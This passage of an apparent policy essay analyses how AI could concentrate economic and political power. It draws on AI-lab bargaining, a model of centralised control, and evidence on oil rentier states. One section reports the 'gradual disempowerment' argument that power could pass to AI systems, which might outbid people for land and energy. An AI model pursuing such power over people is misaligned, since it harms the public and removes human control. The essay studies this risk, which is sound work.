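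OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may not have wanted a product that had cost it $60 billion to lose popular models. SpaceX might also hope to rent data centers to OpenAI, as it does to Anthropic. None of this is confirmed. The new protections may also have satisfied OpenAI, which would mean its original complaint was about trust after all.

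Neither OpenAI nor Cursor could easily force the other to give in. OpenAI could take away models that some Cursor users wanted, but those users had other models to try. Cursor could do without OpenAI's models but would have been less useful. Emerson's account of power predicts a compromise when both sides have fairly good alternatives, as they did here.

Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to stay on good terms with SpaceX, Cursor's owner. Anthropic supplied a large part of what Cursor's users wanted, and SpaceX supplied a large part of the compute Anthropic needed. If Anthropic had withdrawn its models from Cursor, SpaceX could have hinted that it might not renew the contract for Colossus.

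Most companies that build on AI models are in a weaker position than Cursor because they don't have an owner with its own models, data centers and $60 billion to spend. A ten-person company that received the same notice could try another laboratory's model, but it would have nothing to offer OpenAI in return for changing its mind.

### How AI could move control to the center

Cursor also knew things that the laboratories did not, such as which suggested changes its users accepted. Hayek's case against central planning rested on local knowledge of this kind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI will weaken that case. If a machine can record what a local manager knows, and headquarters can process all of it, headquarters no longer needs to let the manager decide.

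Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. First the parties choose who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put in, which no contract can fully specify, and afterwards they bargain over the income. A manager who owns her café can take it with her if the bargaining fails. This raises the income she can expect from learning what her neighborhood likes, so she works harder at it.

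Central ownership has an advantage too, because headquarters can make the cafés work together. Let λ be how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés than when it can use only hers. Let α be the share of the return on her effort that she could still get if she ran her café alone. In the rule the model uses to divide income, her incentives are stronger under central ownership if

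$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

The term α/2 arises because a manager who owns her café can leave with it, an option she loses when headquarters owns it. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If a manager could keep 40 percent of the return on her own, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.2 times as valuable. If she could keep nothing, any gain from coordination would be enough.

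This calculation assumes that headquarters can use a café without its manager. Hayek's point was that it often can't, because the café's value comes from knowledge in the manager's head. In that case, owning the ovens gives headquarters nothing to coordinate, and the manager should own them. But if AI can learn the neighborhood's tastes from sales records and recordings of staff at work, headquarters could own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and the condition above would apply again.

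Headquarters must also be able to make use of so much information. In the version with *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, central ownership is sure to produce more if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is still 0.4. If headquarters can keep track of 20 of them, coordination has to make each manager's effort about seven times as valuable to favor central control. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, about 1.4 times is enough. So AI could favor central control in this model without making coordination any more valuable.

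The conditions show which arrangement produces the most, and the parties in the model choose their arrangement together, but the manager does not necessarily benefit from it. Once headquarters owns her café and has a copy of what she knows, she has nothing to withhold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people in her position to lose bargaining power and have less reason to learn skills.

Their best evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of its founders said the managers' job was to carry out the plan rather than make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers made less than 15 percent of the industry's sales in the 1970s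 and over 40 percent by 2025. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

Other industries have also become more concentrated, though to a lesser degree. Across the American private sector, the average share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that spend more on information technology have also tended to grow larger.

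These figures fit the argument, but most of them predate the kind of AI it is about. Cheap imports, highways and easier borrowing could also have helped large chains. A higher national share doesn't always leave shoppers with less choice, since two chains may have opened in a town that once had a single store. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue. Their one example of an AI running a business is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude manage, and it made no profit.

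Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons why control might stay spread out. AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data. Sending information takes time, which matters for a drone in combat or a vehicle on Mars. Laws can require a human doctor or pilot to make the decision, and people may prefer that. They expect most of the technical reasons to matter less as AI improves, so law and preference would be the main reasons left.

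The argument partly works in reverse for AI laboratories. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that knowledge held at the center can also become easier to copy, which can make decentralization possible where it was not before. In distillation, for example, anyone with access to a model that OpenAI spent heavily to train can collect its answers and use them to train a competitor. A laboratory that sells to millions of customers can learn from all of them, but it also has to expose its best models' answers to copying.

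### How long a lead lasts

So far no AI company has stayed ahead of its rivals. We would expect one to do so if AI moved all useful knowledge to a single company. Yeni Şafak reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, so an AI company that stopped releasing better models could lose much of its business within a year.

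Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent during the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45 percent during the third, when, according to Mowshowitz, customers disliked some of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI cut some of its prices by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. Anthropic was still growing quickly, but with a secure monopoly, it would not have needed to cut prices.

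Open models also limit the laboratories' power, because anyone can download and run one, and its developer can't later take it back. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. A customer worried about receiving a notice like Cursor's could accept that lag and no longer need a laboratory's permission. The customer might also save money, since Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its open Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

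Many customers already use open models, but they spend most of their money on closed ones. Vercel, a company that gives programmers access to many models, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. It shared the remaining traffic with other closed models, so customers must have paid at least about twice as much per unit for Anthropic's models as they paid on average for all the others.

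Those customers presumably paid more because the work was worth it. A company that uses AI to sort email can rely on an older model, but one trying to find a flaw in its software before an attacker does may need the best model available. The four-month lag therefore protects the first company much better than the second. The lag also matters more when AI improves quickly, because models released four months apart then have very different abilities.

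The supply of open models depends on companies that choose to give them away. Some of these companies are trying to catch up with the leaders and may stop releasing their models once they have one worth keeping secret. Governments could also restrict the release of models that are good at hacking. Customers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the newest ones every month.

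Competition between models also does little to change the rest of the supply chain. A company that drops Claude for an open model no longer needs Anthropic, but it still has to run the new model somewhere. It may rent servers from Amazon or Google, which own part of Anthropic, and TSMC will probably have made the chips.

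## Oil states and governments that need few workers

Governments, like AI companies, need other people. Most governments get their money and labor from their own citizens, which gives those citizens some power over them. Governments that sell a lot of oil have needed their citizens less, so their history offers some evidence about what happens when a state's income stops depending on its people's work.

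Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, such as oil, and most of that rent comes from foreign buyers. The theory that this income harms the country, for example by keeping dictators in power, is called the resource curse.

### Why governments need people who work

A government that taxes earnings gains when people earn more. Even a completely selfish ruler would therefore pay for a child's schooling if

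$$t \times \Delta y > c$$

Here *t* is the tax rate, Δ*y* is what the schooling adds to the child's lifetime earnings, and *c* is its cost. If the tax rate is 30 percent and $20,000 of schooling adds $100,000 to earnings, the ruler collects $30,000 in extra tax. Rulers have a similar reason to build roads and avoid driving skilled people abroad.

People can also refuse to work or pay taxes. If a government got all its income from taxes on work, a general strike could cut off all of it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series about AI, puts oil's share of government revenue in Saudi Arabia at about 75 percent, so the Saudi government would keep most of its income even if Saudis stopped paying taxes.

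Rulers who need taxes may have to give taxpayers a say in return. Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings tried to raise taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this applied to the Middle East, where he found that heavy taxes had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

Oil weakens people's power to refuse more directly than it weakens the case for schools. In the example, the ruler makes $10,000 on each pupil with or without oil, so a ruler who neglects schools must have some other reason. He may fear that educated people would demand a say in government, or oil exports may have pushed up the currency so far that the other industries that would have employed those people could not compete.

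### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested the theory on 113 countries with data from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been before. He estimated that oil exports lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on them as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995.

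The effect was larger in poor countries. He estimated that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Metal and ore exports had a similar effect to oil exports, but exports of food and other crops did not. We would expect this if work and taxes matter, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to private growers.

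Ross's direct test of the tax explanation gave it only modest support. When he added the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Adding government spending shrank it by 7 percent, and military spending by 6 percent. Most of the effect remained unexplained, although these measures are crude.

A more serious problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

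In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) relied entirely on comparisons of this kind, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. In their main test, countries became slightly more democratic as oil income rose. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals individually. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

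Andersen and Ross (2014) answered in *The Big Oil Change* that governments did not control the oil money for most of those two centuries. Foreign companies kept much of it until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. They cite an estimate that these takeovers raised governments' share of the profits from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross then used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate how likely a country was to become democratic in any one year.

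| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy. At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming one over those 22 years, compared with 29 percent for a dictatorship in the second group and 15 percent for one in the third.

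Andersen and Ross also faulted Haber and Menaldo for drawing conclusions from oil countries without comparing them with others. Oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster, so oil could still have slowed democratization in the countries that had it.

This reply is persuasive about the timing but less so about the cause. Andersen and Ross write that they cannot prove government control of the oil money made the difference, because they lack good data on when each country took over its industry. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if they assume the effect began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume it began after 1984.

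O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several other statistical methods in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of political freedom. Ross (2018) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that most published studies fit the theory, but that researchers disagree considerably about how the curse works.

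The evidence better supports the narrow claim that oil has helped existing dictatorships survive since about 1980. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil income had, on average, no effect on countries that were already democracies.

### What was there before the oil

Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil in the North Sea. By then it already had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. Drago and Laine put oil's share of its government revenue at about 30 percent, so most of the revenue comes from other sources, above all from people who work.

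Equatorial Guinea, in west central Africa, became a dictatorship soon after independence in 1968. Teodoro Obiang seized power in 1979, and when companies began pumping large amounts of oil in the 1990s, the money went to the small group around him. In 2010, 109 of every thousand children born there still died young, down from 263 in 1971.

Oman had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, a little over $8,000 a year, and was also ruled by an autocrat, Sultan Qaboos. Yet its child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births over the same period. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers with oil share the money when they fear a revolt. When Qaboos took power in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the south.

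Omanis could therefore still withhold their obedience. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who spends money out of fear can go back to repression once the danger has passed. That is possible, but Oman's child mortality kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended in 1975. Omanis were treated well but did not get much say in how their country was run, while Norwegians had both good treatment and political power.

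### The argument that AI would work like oil

Rudolf Laine argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI that replaces workers would give society less reason to care about people. By capital he meant factories and data centers as well as money. He and Luke Drago then developed the comparison with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*.

One argument starts from the premise that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money or could threaten their hold on power. AI that can do most work would need enormous investment, so a few companies would control it. Employers would replace workers with it, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Public schools and support for the unemployed would no longer pay for themselves, so governments would cut them, and people with no earnings would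 have little means of resisting.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If governments came to rely on AI companies as oil states rely on oil, they would take that as a sign of the curse. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Corporate tax revenue could be a misleading sign, though, because companies whose workers are essential also pay tax on their profits.

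Most parents would probably still want a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that this will not matter if the parents have no income and the government has no reason to fund the school. They answer the objection that companies need customers by saying that the owners of AI could produce for themselves and one another. For example, someone who wanted to settle Mars could use a great deal of output without selling anything to the public.

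*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human labor to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. People can direct production through their purchases mainly because they have wages to spend.

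In their account, companies that keep people in charge of decisions then lose business to companies that hand those decisions to AI. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less useful even before AI can do the work. Governments begin to rely on taxes from AI and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few people will hold the power everyone else has lost, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems.

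One possible result is that people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, as happens to workers in Restrepo's model. A worse one is that AI systems outbid people for the land and energy they need to live.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing a recession, or by leading voters to restrict AI while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but they think companies that profit from replacing people would use some of their profits to influence politics, as tobacco companies did for decades. Their argument is strongest if the companies' influence grows faster than public alarm.

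In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning a severe outcome with a low probability, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

### Where the comparison fails

An oil state that neglects its own citizens still needs someone to drill wells, treat patients and guard the palace. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work. The state also needs foreign factories to make its imports and foreign customers to buy its oil. AGI with capable robots could supply the skills and many of the goods as well as the income, so a government that had both might not need its own people or foreigners.

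The few citizens an oil state needs can have great power. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, which helped bring down the shah within months. If machines had run the oil fields, the government would have kept its main source of income.

AI could also weaken the case for schools in a way that oil does not. If AI could do much of what graduates do, the $20,000 of schooling in the earlier example might add only $40,000 to lifetime earnings. The ruler would then get back $12,000 and lose $8,000 on every pupil.

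Oil will run out or lose its buyers one day, which gives the rulers of oil states a reason to prepare. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia has reformed its treatment of women while trying to build up other industries. A government funded by AI would not expect its income to run out, so it would have less reason to make its people productive.

In other respects, AI looks less dangerous than oil. Private companies own the leading models, much as foreign companies once controlled most of the oil in poorer countries. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only when governments took control of the profits. A government that taxed several competing AI companies would have less control over its income than one that owned an oil field, and the companies could lobby or move away.

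However, most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If their employers replaced workers with AI rented from American or Chinese companies, their governments would lose income tax and gain little revenue to replace it. These governments would still need their people, who could contribute less, and might come to depend on the AI companies or their home countries.

Many rich countries already have democratic institutions, as Norway did when it found oil. This is probably the most hopeful part of the comparison between AI and oil, because Norway's democracy handled the windfall. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so Norway's experience is not evidence that a democracy would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed, and no country has yet been in that position.

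### Owning a share instead of earning a wage

If people could no longer earn an income from work, they could still get one from ownership. Norway puts its oil money into a public fund that invests abroad. By 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, according to Drago and Laine, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3 percent of that each year would provide about $9,000 per person, and the fund would keep its value if its investments earned at least 3 percent after inflation.

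Norway uses money from its oil fund to help pay for public services. Alaska's Permanent Fund, also built on oil, pays part of its earnings to residents in cash. A government could finance either kind of fund with shares in AI companies or taxes on their profits. A fund can also buy foreign shares, so a country without its own AI company could receive some of the gains if it bought the shares before they became too expensive.

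Such income would strengthen people's position with employers, because they could more easily refuse or leave a job. By Emerson's reasoning, though, it would not strengthen their position with whoever pays the income, since the payer may need nothing from them.

Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes from AI companies and pays 40 of it to the public. The government would lose none of that revenue if the public went on strike, and it would save 40 by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that redistribution could make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. Anyone relying on governments to correct the economy would also need a way to keep those governments responsive to the public.

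People who live on payments from the owners of AI systems could still choose where to spend the money, so a boycott could hurt one company by sending its customers to another. But if the whole public refused to buy anything, the owners would still have the machines, land and energy, and could use them for something else. Unlike workers on strike, who withhold labor the owners need, these consumers would only give up their claim to part of the output.

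A government that has to win elections still needs its citizens, even if it doesn't need their labor. In Alaska, this has given voters some influence over the dividend but not control of it. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, to $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend became the main issue in the next election for governor, and the winner had promised full payments, but the legislature went on paying less in most years.

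Owning shares directly would be safer than receiving a payment, because a government can cut a payment by spending less but would have to confiscate shares. However, people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many soon sold them cheaply to buyers who were building up large holdings. A law could forbid such sales, or a public fund could prevent them by holding the shares on citizens' behalf. The fund's managers would then cast the shareholder votes, and the public would have to control the managers through the same government it was trying not to depend on.
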